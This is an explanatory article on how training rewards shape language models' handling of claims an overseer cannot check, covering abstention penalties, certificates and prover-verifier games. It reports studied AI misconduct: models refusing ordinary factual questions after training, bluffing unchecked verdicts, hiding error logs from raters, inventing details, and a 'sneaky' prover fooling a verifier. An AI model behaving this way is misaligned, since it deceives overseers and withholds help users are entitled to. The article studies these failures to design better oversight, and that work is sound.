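# Training AI models to treat claims an overseer cannot check differently from claims it can

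## What it means for a claim to be checkable, and why the reward for unchecked claims matters

AI developers train language models partly by having an overseer score their answers, then making high-scoring answers more likely. The overseer may be a person, a program or a second model. Its time and knowledge are limited, so it can establish whether some claims are true but needs another way to handle the rest. Training acts only on the score, so depending on how the overseer scores claims it cannot check, a model may learn to admit the limits of its knowledge, to attach doubts to everything, to speak vaguely, or to assert whatever sounds good.

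In a made-up example, a user asks about the old Tay Bridge in Scotland, and a model answers: "The bridge collapsed on 28 December 1879 with a train on it. Dundee's newspapers gave the inquiry more space in 1880 than they gave the general election. The driver felt the deck sway before the girders fell." An overseer with a search engine can confirm the date in a minute. Checking the claim about the newspapers would take days of measuring columns in an archive. No one could check the claim about the driver, because everyone on the train died.

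A claim is checkable, then, when a particular overseer could establish whether it is true with the time, tools and knowledge it has.

### True, well-grounded, checkable

A claim can be checkable, true or well grounded without being the other two. A claim is well grounded if the model has a good basis for it, such as training text, a document in front of it or a calculation. *The Polite Liar* (2025) gives the case of a model that tells a customer "Your package arrives Tuesday" without access to tracking data. The model has no grounds for the claim, but the parcel may well come on Tuesday, and the customer will find out whether it does. A rain forecast built on good data can turn out false. A model may also accurately report a fact from a web page in its training data, even though nobody can confirm it now that the page is gone.

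A claim can be more or less well supported, and it is possible to test that support without knowing whether the claim is true. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, had models choose between two options, then repeated the question, reordered the options, substituted equivalent wording, and narrowed or widened the situation. They counted a recommendation as strongly supported if it stayed the same through every variation, and as unsupported if it changed when the options were reordered. In all seven models, stronger support on this test was associated with more agreement among independent human respondents, and the association was significant in six. Stability is only a proxy for support, since a model can repeat a popular myth consistently. Stated confidence looks like a worse proxy. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*,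 found that four families of models reported more confidence in plausible fabrications than in answers they got right.

Even researchers who measure factual accuracy can treat unchecked claims as if they were not false. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) describes an encyclopedia written from what language models have stored in their weights, with an audit of 20,092 claims. As the subjects grew more obscure, the share of claims the audit confirmed fell from 94% to 56%, while the share it found false stayed under 2%. The share it could not verify grew as Wikipedia's coverage thinned. Over 40% of the claims about the most obscure subjects had no verdict, and any number of them could be wrong, so the audit does not establish *LLMPEDIA*'s conclusion that the model asserts no more falsehoods on obscure subjects.

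*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) makes a related distinction between truthfulness, where what the system says is true, and honesty, where the system says what it believes. It recommends aiming for truthfulness, partly because an evaluator can compare a statement with the world without having to decide what a machine believes. That advantage disappears when nobody can check the claim, and training then has to rely on the model's grounds for the claim and its candour about them.

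### Checkable by whom

Mason and Anand give their overseer a fixed verification budget. In their example, a model is asked what a Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. An honest model reports the conclusion if the study exists and declines to answer if it doesn't. When the budget is too small to check whether the study exists, a plausible summary looks the same to the overseer in both cases, so the overseer has to give it the same reward. With a budget large enough for a proper literature search, the overseer can tell the two cases apart.

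How hard a claim is to check depends more on the claim itself than on its topic. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) uses logic puzzles in which one clue is enough to refute a wrong answer to one question, while refuting a wrong answer to another question about the same puzzle takes four to sixteen clues. Language models had to check the answers while a user kept insisting on the wrong one. With extended reasoning switched off, eight models gave in 6.4% of the time when one clue was enough and 29.7% when it took many. Maximum reasoning made the many-clue claims checkable for two of these models, which had given in 19.2% and 12.5% of the time without extended reasoning and never gave in with it.

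A claim can also be checkable when its denial is not. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies models that judge whether a computer program works. A model that calls a program buggy can supply an input that makes the program fail, and a test confirms the failure. Such an input is a certificate, meaning evidence attached to a claim that lets the overseer check it. No set of passed tests certifies that a program is correct, because the program might fail on the next input.

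New tools can also make more claims checkable. "I don't know" is a claim about the model itself, and Evans and colleagues expected that overseers could evaluate such claims directly only if tools for inspecting a model's internals became reliable. Mason and Anand tested a simple signal, how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words. It scored 0.757 at telling sound answers from unsound ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That is good enough to help an overseer decide which answers to check first, but not to replace checking them.

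Some claims cannot be checked by anyone. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) separates fully verifiable tasks, such as arithmetic, from tasks that become verifiable once someone supplies missing context, such as a diagnosis that needs more tests, and from unverifiable tasks, where correctness depends on taste and has no fixed value. The train driver's last sensations fit none of these categories well, because there was a true answer but the evidence for it is gone.

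### How training uses the score

In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, the overseer assigns each one a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make highly rewarded answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward usually comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it comes from an automated check that compares the answer with a known solution or runs the model's code against tests.

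One widely used algorithm is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to DeepSeekMath. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely. (The standard version also divides the difference by the group's standard deviation.)

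Training compares each answer's reward with the average for its group, so only differences within the group affect what the model learns. Suppose the model gives eight answers to a question the overseer cannot check, and five make a claim while three decline. If a claim earns 0.5 and declining earns 0, the average is about 0.31. Each claim is then 0.19 above the average and each refusal 0.31 below it, so training pushes the model towards making claims, whether or not they are true. If claims and refusals both earn 0, every answer equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls such prompts "zero-variance".

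### An illustration with numbers

The figures here are made up to keep the arithmetic easy. A model believes a claim with probability *q*, and its beliefs are well calibrated: of the claims it holds with probability 0.9, nine in ten are true. It can state the claim or stay silent, and silence earns 0. With probability *v* the overseer checks the claim, which then earns 1 if true and −3 if false. Otherwise the claim goes unchecked and earns a fixed amount *u*. The expected reward for speaking is

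*v*(*q* − 3(1 − *q*)) + (1 − *v*)*u*

and speaking pays when this is above 0. Under full checking, that means whenever *q* is above 0.75.

| How the overseer treats claims | *v* | *u* | *q* | Expected reward | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks them all | 1 | n/a | 0.9 | +0.60 | speaking |
| Checks them all | 1 | n/a | 0.1 | −2.60 | silence |
| Checks a tenth, penalizes the rest | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.9 | −0.39 | silence |
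| Checks a tenth, rewards the rest | 0.1 | +0.5 | 0.1 | +0.19 | speaking |
| Checks a tenth, scores the rest 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | +0.06 | speaking |
| Checks a tenth, scores the rest 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.26 | silence |

With the penalty, the model does better to withhold a claim that is probably true, and even one it is certain of, which would earn −0.35 on average. With the bonus, it gains by making a claim that is probably false, and a claim it knows to be false still earns +0.15 on average. At this rate of checking, the model's beliefs affect whether it does better to make a claim or withhold it only if *u*, the reward for an unchecked claim, is between about −0.11 and +0.33. If the overseer checks only one claim in a hundred, that range shrinks to between about −0.01 and +0.03, which leaves very little room for error in setting *u*.

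Setting *u* to 0 avoids the distortion. Speaking is then worthwhile for exactly the same claims as under full checking, though the incentive is a tenth as strong. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) analyses a similar scheme for students who mark each other's essays. With some probability, a teaching assistant also marks the essay, and the student is rewarded for agreeing with the assistant. If the essay isn't checked, the student gets a constant reward. Because that reward doesn't depend on the student's mark, careful, truthful marking can be the student's best strategy regardless of what the others do, provided checks are frequent enough to make the effort of reading worthwhile. Those students have to hand in a mark, but a model can decline to make a claim, so a constant reward for unchecked claims avoids distorting its choice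 only if it equals the reward for silence. If silence earned 0.2 in the example, the neutral value of *u* would also be 0.2.

Larger penalties may not make up for rarer checks, even when the expected penalty is the same. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a small model against a reward model and audited some of its answers at random with a more trusted score. They varied the audit rate and the fine but kept their product constant. A language-model judge preferred the trained model to the starting one 66.6% of the time with no audits, 67.2% with audits of 2% of answers and a fine of 50, and 71.4% with audits of 20% and a fine of 5. The researchers think rare audits helped less partly because a few answers with enormous fines dominate each training step.

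The calculation also assumes that the model cannot tell which claims the overseer will check. If it can, *v* is 0 for the claims it can tell will go unchecked, and their expected reward is *u*, whatever the model believes. At *u* = 0 there is no incentive in either direction, so the model's behavior on those claims depends on what it learned elsewhere.

### Where the reward for unchecked claims comes from

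Trainers seldom choose *u* deliberately. Evans and colleagues pointed out that when a system understands a topic better than its evaluators and makes a claim they cannot verify, they must either penalize it and lose the benefit of its knowledge, or assume it is correct and let it lie freely. Often *u* depends on how raters guess about what they cannot check. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from its rater. If the rater takes a clean log as a good sign, training teaches the assistant to hide errors. In another of the paper's examples, the assistant learns to produce needlessly long logs to look good.

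Wang and colleagues provide something close to a natural experiment with two reward models that do not verify facts and that score unverified answers in opposite ways. One favoured confident, specific answers. Models trained against it invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of probes, but they had done so in 83% and 95% of probes before training, so training had little room to raise the rate. The other favoured displays of diligence, and training against it had a large effect. The share of ordinary factual questions left unanswered rose from 10% to 67% in one model and from 21% to 98% in the other. Instead of answering, the models typically explained how to look the answer up. Correct answers fell from 41% to 21% and from 35% to 2%. These models had one to two billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, but nothing in the mechanism depends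 on size.

Scores that reflect satisfaction seem to tend towards a positive *u*. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the frequency of unverified claims by 55.6% on the Marketplace benchmark, while the share of responses with the top satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%. On the two other benchmarks, unverified claims increased much less, by 9.4% and 4.2%. Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately create a positive *u* by giving the verdict "correct" a fixed reward without checking it. When the program is buggy, that verdict is a bluff, a confident claim made because it is rewarded without being checked. Some of their models learned to bluff in this way.

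A trainer cannot tell from the training log whether a verifier has rewarded wrong answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) considers an automated verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, all for the same reward. The verifier's output, the rewards and the updates to the model are the same whether all the accepted answers are right or some are wrong. The logs are therefore identical, and no monitor that reads only the log can distinguish the two cases. Somebody has to audit a sample of accepted answers by other means.

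### What a trainer might want instead

The model had several other options for the sentence about the train driver. It could have abstained by leaving the sentence out, which would have misled nobody but lost any truth the sentence held. It could have added a hedge, such as "probably". Evans and colleagues were inclined to permit any claim made with suitable doubt. They saw a danger that every statement would then carry caveats, though they expected users to prefer systems that avoid this. The model could also have labelled the claim as one that no surviving record can confirm. A label tells the reader more than a hedge does, but the model has to distinguish what can be checked from what can't, and the reader may be able to check different things than the overseer. Finally, the model could have offered supporting evidence, such as any testimony to the inquiry about how the bridge behaved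 under earlier trains. This would give the overseer something related to check, though it would not prove what the driver felt.

There are four competing views on how to train for this. One is to score "I don't know" above a confident error, so that a model makes a claim only when it is sure enough. Another is to reward only claims that come with a certificate. A third, debate, aims to extend what the overseer can check by training an opposing model to find flaws that a weaker judge can then confirm. The fourth is to train honesty on claims the overseer can check and rely on it carrying over to claims the overseer can't. Evans and colleagues called this the simplest hope, and thought it very unclear whether it would hold.

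## The case for rewarding "I don't know"

On most tests of language models, a right answer earns a point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. An unsure model therefore loses nothing by guessing and sometimes gains a point. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is why models still state falsehoods with confidence after years of work to stop them. They propose scoring errors lower than abstentions, using arithmetic that is more than fifty years old.

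### When answering pays

A machine that sorts letters can pass an illegible address to a clerk instead of guessing. Researchers call this selective prediction, or classification with a reject option, and C. K. Chow published the optimal rule for it in 1970. Suppose a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −*L*. If the system's best answer has probability *p* of being right, answering earns on average

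*p* − *L*(1 − *p*) = (1 + *L*)*p* − *L*

Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining, which scores 0, whenever *p* is above *L*/(1 + *L*). With no penalty, the threshold is 0, so the system should always answer. A penalty of 1 raises the threshold to 0.5, and a penalty of 100 raises it to about 0.99.

In a hypothetical example, a perfectly calibrated model takes a 100-question quiz. It is 95% sure of each of its answers to 40 questions, 80% sure on 30, 60% on 20 and 30% on the last 10.

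| Penalty *L* | Threshold | Answered | Right | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of answers | Score | Score if it answered everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 77 | 23 | 23% | 77 | 77 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 90 | 74 | 16 | 18% | 58 | 54 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 70 | 62 | 8 | 11% | 38 | 8 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 40 | 38 | 2 | 5% | 20 | −130 |

A higher penalty lowers the error rate, but it also lowers coverage, the share of questions the model answers. As the penalty rises, the model loses more right answers for each wrong one it avoids. Between penalties of 1 and 3, it loses 12 right answers to avoid 8 wrong ones, and between 3 and 9 it loses 24 to avoid 6. How high to set the penalty depends on how much harm an error does, and somebody has to decide that before the rule can be applied.

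The model only has to determine whether *p* is above or below the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 0.8, it makes no difference whether *p* is 0.88 or 0.96.

A trainer can also reward abstentions instead of penalizing errors. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a reward of 0.75 for "I don't know" gives the same confidence threshold for answering as a penalty of 3 for errors. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) fix the rewards for right and wrong answers at 1 and −1 and vary the reward for abstaining.

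### Where confident errors come from

Kalai and colleagues explain these errors in two stages, starting with pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. They compare producing valid statements with a task that looks easier, sorting statements into valid and invalid. Any language model can be used for sorting, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. A model that seldom produced errors would therefore sort well, so where no one could sort well, the model must produce errors. Its error rate is at least twice its rate of sorting mistakes, apart from some correction terms that are often small.

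Models make few spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns they can learn, but birthdays follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong, even if all of that text is true.

The result doesn't make such errors inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues note that a program that used a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, and answered "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. The bound applies to a model whose probabilities still match its training text, and later training can change those probabilities.

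In the second stage, that later training, they blame the scoring. If answers are marked only right or wrong and abstaining earns nothing, the highest-scoring response is always some guess, whatever the model believes. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade responses on a scale, and even there an abstention might rank below a passable answer that contains invented facts. Developers use such scores to choose data, training methods and which models to release, so the scores influence a model's behavior even when no one trains on the benchmark itself.

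OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The company's o4-mini model got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. Its gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. By accuracy, o4-mini is slightly better. If each error cost a point, o4-mini would score −51 per hundred questions and the other model −4. (Saying "I don't know" every time would beat both.)

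### Putting the threshold in the question

Researchers have used tests that penalize errors before. Kalai and colleagues want to add penalties to the mainstream benchmarks, because a few specialist hallucination tests cannot outweigh all the others that reward guessing. They also want each question to include its scoring rule: answer only if you are more than *t* confident, because a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points and "I don't know" scores 0. For *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, although their 2025 paper gives it as 2. Some human exams, such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have also penalized wrong answers.

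Stating the confidence threshold in the question lets a single model do best at every threshold by adjusting how readily it answers. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioral calibration. If the threshold is hidden, no single level of caution is always best, because a bold model scores higher when the penalty for errors is small and a cautious one when it is large. Evaluators can test for behavioral calibration by comparing accuracy and error rates at different thresholds, without asking the model for a numerical confidence.

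The revised version of *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. All four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better to abstain on every question.

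The same experiment supports the claim about developers' incentives. Kalai and colleagues added a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. When the questions did not mention scoring, the safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have rejected it. A version adapted to the scoring, used when the questions stated it, improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero.

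### Training on the penalty

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) first tested whether a warning in the prompt was enough to make models abstain. They told 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer and should maximize their expected score. On MedQA, a set of 1,273 medical exam questions, no model abstained at any penalty, though error rates ranged from 6% to 36%. With a penalty of 100, even a 6% error rate loses about 5 points per question. Abstentions were also close to zero on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On one GSM8K problem with a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3 noted that the question was ambiguous, wrote that "I don't know" was the safest reply, and then gave a wrong number.

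GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was the exception. GPT-4o abstained on 4.91% of these with no penalty and on 20.76% with a penalty of 100. SimpleQA is also hard, and that difficulty may explain the four newer models' greater caution there as much as any progress between model generations does.

Mohamadi and colleagues then trained models with the penalty as part of the reward, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. It changes the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards so that a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −*L*. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, for each of several penalties. The task was to solve logic puzzles in which some islanders always lie, the others never do, and the solver must work out who lies.

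Without a penalty, the model almost never abstained and got 84% of the puzzles right. With a penalty of 1, it declined about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones, and it was right on 95% of those it answered. With a penalty of 10, its accuracy on the puzzles it answered rose above 99%. The model never saw the researchers' easy and hard labels, so it must have picked up on something that correlated with its chances of success.

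They repeated the experiment with a 4-billion-parameter model on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Penalty in training | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Right, as a share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

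A penalty of 1 removes almost half the errors and lowers the share of right answers by less than one percentage point. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 lowers right answers by 19 points and errors by only 2.5. That is worth it if an error does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good, but not if it does only five times as much. An excessive penalty can also stop a model from answering at all, as happened to the puzzle model at 20 and to Bottman and Oblomkov's model on GSM8K. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) presents this danger as a caveat to error penalties in general.

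A system can also use abstentions to decide where to send a question next. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each logic puzzle to their most cautious model first and passed it to a bolder one whenever a model declined to answer. This sequence solved 88.1% of the puzzles, using an average of 2.2 queries each. A human expert could replace the last model in the sequence.

One result counts against the idea of stating the threshold in the question. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model on MATH with a penalty that varied from problem to problem and was stated in the prompt. The model's abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points from the lowest penalty to the highest, compared with 34 for the separately trained models. A model can do fairly well by ignoring the stated penalty and always acting as if it were the average, 3.6. Another model, trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6, did slightly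 better than the one trained on varying penalties. Behavioral calibration requires one model to adapt to every threshold, and this kind of training produced little adaptation.

### Confidence inside longer answers

A bare "I don't know" suits a question with one answer, but a biography makes dozens of claims. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* treats the whole text as an error if any of them is false. The paper acknowledges that counting degrees of error would be natural, and that people also signal doubt by hedging, leaving out details or asking a question.

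Band, Li and colleagues (2024) had already studied longer texts in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. They considered abstention a poor outcome in itself because it tells the reader nothing. A doctor can do more with a note that gives one condition a 60% chance and mentions two alternatives than with a note that names none. They therefore defined a model as linguistically calibrated if people who rely on its text make forecasts that come true as often as their stated probabilities imply.

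Their training had two steps. In the first, the model wrote many paragraphs on the same topic, and a second language model merged them into one, adding confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. If nine in ten paragraphs gave the same answer, the merged paragraph would state about 90% confidence in it. The model then learned to imitate these merged paragraphs.

The second step was reinforcement learning. The researchers took a trivia question with a known answer and asked the model for a paragraph on its subject, without showing it the question. Another network, standing in for the reader, read the paragraph and assigned probabilities to possible answers. The main part of the reward was the logarithm of the probability that this network gave to the correct answer.

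This reward favours accurate confidence. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and one has a 0.9 chance of being right given what the model knows. If the paragraph leads the reader to put 0.9 on that answer, the reward averages −0.33. If it leads the reader to put 0.5 or an overconfident 0.999 on that answer, the reward averages −0.69.

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, to be linguistically calibrated and compared it with a version trained only to answer correctly. The calibrated model was at least as accurate, and both people and simulated readers made much better calibrated forecasts from its text. Although it was trained only on trivia, the improvement held for science and biomedical questions and for biographies of 500 people. It also got a higher share of its claims right in the biographies, which the researchers attributed to the claims being less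 precise.

### Where there is no answer key

All these rewards depend on someone having the right answer. Mohamadi and colleagues compare the model's answer with a stored solution and leave tasks that can't be checked exactly to future work. Band and colleagues score the reader's forecast against the answer to a trivia question. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) reports that TruthRL, which also scores right answers, errors and abstentions differently, uses a model to judge correctness. That makes marking cheaper, but the judging model is then the overseer, and it cannot check everything either.

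An overseer cannot apply the penalty *L* to an error it cannot detect, so any restraint the model shows on uncheckable claims has to carry over from checkable ones. In the Tay Bridge example, the model would have to learn restraint on dates and apply it to what the driver felt, and the reward does not guarantee this.

Even if the restraint does carry over, it depends on how unsure the model is, not on whether anyone can check the claim. Suppose the model has read several vivid retellings of the disaster and is 90% sure that the driver felt the deck sway. With a penalty of 3, it should state this as plainly as it states the date, and it has no reason to add that nobody can confirm it. This does little harm if about 90% of such claims are true. But if only 40% are true, each would score 0.4 − 3 × 0.6 = −1.4 on average, and the overseer never finds out. If the model were this overconfident about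 dates, which the overseer can check, the penalties would teach it to be more careful.

Work on selective prediction ran into the same difficulty long before language models. Chow's rule assumes that the system knows the probabilities, but *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that this is seldom true in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of input. A trainer could likewise require higher confidence for the kinds of claim on which a model is overconfident, but would need checked examples of each kind to set the thresholds.

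Those who favour this approach can reasonably reply that calibrated confidence is what an overseer needs when it cannot check a claim. A doctor often has to choose a treatment before anyone can confirm the diagnosis, and good probabilities are the best help available. Band and colleagues draw on a proof that someone with calibrated forecasts can estimate the expected loss from a decision as accurately as if they knew the true probabilities. On this argument, once the reader has a sound probability, labelling the claim as uncheckable adds nothing to the decision. The overseer can also focus its limited checking time on the claims where the model is least sure. And because calibration is a property of groups of claims, the overseer can test it on a sample instead of checking every claim.

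Those probabilities can be unreliable. Mohamadi and colleagues compared Reinforced Hesitation with a method that trains a model to state a numerical confidence, then applied Chow's threshold to that confidence. The two methods would make identical decisions if the confidence were perfectly calibrated and the answers were the same. On MATH, they performed about equally when errors carried no penalty. At a penalty of 10, their rates of wrong answers were still similar, at 2.6% and 2.8%, but the confidence-stating model got only 42.7% of the problems right, against 62.9% for Reinforced Hesitation. Many of its correct answers fell below the threshold, while some of its wrong ones had high confidence. The problems had an answer key, which the training used throughout.

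The sample also has to contain the right kind of claim. If an overseer checks 100 dates that the model gave with 80% confidence and finds 80 of them correct, it learns how far to trust the model's 80% confidence about dates. For claims that are expensive to check, like the one about Dundee's newspapers, the overseer could pay for a few dozen days in the archive to find out whether the model is also right 80% of the time on those. It can't do this for claims about what the driver felt, because it has no way to check any of them.

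## The case for paying only for claims that come with checkable evidence

Penalizing errors does not deter the ones the overseer cannot detect. A stricter rule rewards a claim only if the model attaches a certificate that the overseer can check. A claim without a certificate, such as an invented detail about the driver on the Tay Bridge, earns the same as silence, however convincing it sounds. In the earlier formula, the model can now raise *v* to 1 by supplying something to check.

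### Why checking can be easier than finding

In a made-up example, a program treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year. A model claims that the program is wrong and gives the input 1900 as evidence. The overseer runs the program on 1900, gets "leap year", and sees from a calendar that 1900 had no 29 February. Finding that input required knowing that century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400, but the overseer could check the claim with one run and a calendar.

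Now suppose the model claims that the program is right and attaches some passed tests. The program gives the right answer for every year from 1901 to 2099, so the model could attach 199 passed tests to support a false claim. Showing that a program is right for all inputs takes a different certificate, such as a proof that another program can check line by line. A trainer who rewards only claims with certificates will therefore hear about bugs more readily than about correct programs. A trainer who wants to hear about both may be tempted to reward the verdict "correct" without checking it, as Bottman and Oblomkov did.

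How much easier it is to check an answer than to produce one depends on the task. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and estimated how much a model's accuracy would rise if it kept trying until a second model accepted its answer. The gains were larger for Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than for questions of general or specialist knowledge. Anyone can check a completed Sudoku grid by looking at its rows, columns and boxes. But checking a bare factual answer such as "1953" takes much the same knowledge as producing it, so the model has to bring in outside evidence. Lu and colleagues also found that models were more likely to accept wrong answers that resembled their own solutions, so a copy of the model makes a poor overseer.

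A model can also submit a bad certificate in case the overseer accepts it. Chow's threshold applies here too, but to the chance that the certificate is accepted instead of the chance that the claim is right. If rejected certificates carry no penalty, submitting any certificate with some chance of acceptance raises the model's expected reward.

### Training a model to write solutions that a weaker model can check

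Proofs in a formal language and failing inputs have mechanical checkers, but most explanations are in prose. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained a strong model, the prover, to write solutions that a much weaker model, the verifier, could check. The verifier gives each solution a score *v* between 0 and 1. Their definition of checkability has two conditions:

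- Completeness: for every problem, the helpful prover's solution is correct and *v* = 1.
- Soundness: for every problem and every prover from the same family of models, if the solution is incorrect, then *v* = 0.

Both conditions are needed, because a verifier that rejected everything would be sound but useless, and one that accepted everything would be easy to fool. The soundness condition covers only provers from the same family because the aim is to decide whether to trust that kind of system. Neural networks will not meet either condition perfectly, so the researchers measured how often the helpful prover was right and how hard it was to fool the verifier.

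They adapted a game that Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021, in which the verifier commits to a way of judging and the prover then responds as well as it can. They proved that a verifier and a helpful prover meet both conditions exactly when they are part of a stable outcome of this game. The proof assumes that a prover can be any function from problems to solutions. Language models are a much narrower class of functions, so the theorem is a reason to try the training, but it doesn't guarantee the result.

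Both models came from the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the verifier's pretraining used about a thousandth as much compute as the prover's. The task was grade-school mathematics with an answer key, with half the problems used to train the verifier and half to train the prover. In each round, the verifier first learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using equal numbers of each. The prover then trained by reinforcement learning, with a prompt that randomly assigned it a helpful or "sneaky" role. In the helpful role, it received a reward for correct solutions that the verifier scored above average. In the sneaky role, it received a reward for incorrect solutions that scored above average. Any solution with a below-average score received −1, whether or not it was correct.

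The new solutions, including the sneaky ones, then went into the verifier's training data for the next round, so the same trick was less likely to work again. Both models started each round from their original weights.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives examples of the sneaky prover's work. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly calculated that Shawna is 9, but then wrote that 5 times 9 is 36. By the third round, it calculated Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 75. The arithmetic in that answer is right, so a reader has to go back to the question to find the error.

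Kirchner and colleagues tested how readable the solutions were by giving contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each one was correct. They also trained a prover only to get correct answers. Its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways and became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors judging these highly optimized solutions as judging less optimized ones. The helpful prover's solutions stayed as easy to judge as the original model's.

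Making the helpful prover legible halved its gain in accuracy compared with training for correctness alone. Researchers call this loss the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports the difference as about 60% versus 80%.

The finding about helpful solutions is based on almost 16,000 judgments. The finding that people had more trouble with sneaky solutions from later rounds has less support. It comes from a pilot in which ten contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that learning or fatigue affected the results.

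The size of the verifier also mattered. When the verifier had a tenth of the usual compute, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. When it was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool from round to round. The researchers suspect these problems were not just the result of poorly chosen settings, but they could not rule that out.

The method also depends on the answer key. In one variant, the prover's reward was the verifier's score, with no check on whether the answer was right. These provers tended to end up writing convincing wrong answers, though it took longer in later rounds, and some of the larger verifiers were not fooled at any point in the 8,000 training steps. An overseer that rewards whatever persuades it is in much the same position. Where no answer key exists, the habit of writing checkable solutions would have to carry over from problems that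 have one. Kirchner and colleagues trained on a single dataset and did not test whether it does.

### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Part of the legibility tax may come from using a single text both to find the answer and to justify it. Kirchner and colleagues suggested training a second model to turn the first one's working into a readable justification, and Kim and Lee did so. They trained a solver for correctness, froze it, and trained a "translator" to rewrite its solutions for a weaker verifier while keeping the same final answer. A sneaky translator is given the true answer so that it can avoid it, and it writes convincing arguments for wrong answers.

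This required changing the definition. Under the original completeness condition, the prover has to be right every time. Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the prover's solution when it is correct. A prover can then fail on some problems and still count as checkable, provided the verifier rejects its wrong answers.

| System | Accuracy on grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|
| Base model | 9.6% |
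| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. The design nearly guarantees that result, and it is harder to show that the translations are easier to check. The sneaky translator did need more training steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, and the faithful translator's text generally became shorter and better structured. But Kim and Lee did not test this with people. Their solver was a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, and the ordinary game in their comparison did not let the prover reason before writing its proof, which they acknowledge could explain much of that game's low score.

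### Answers backed by quotations

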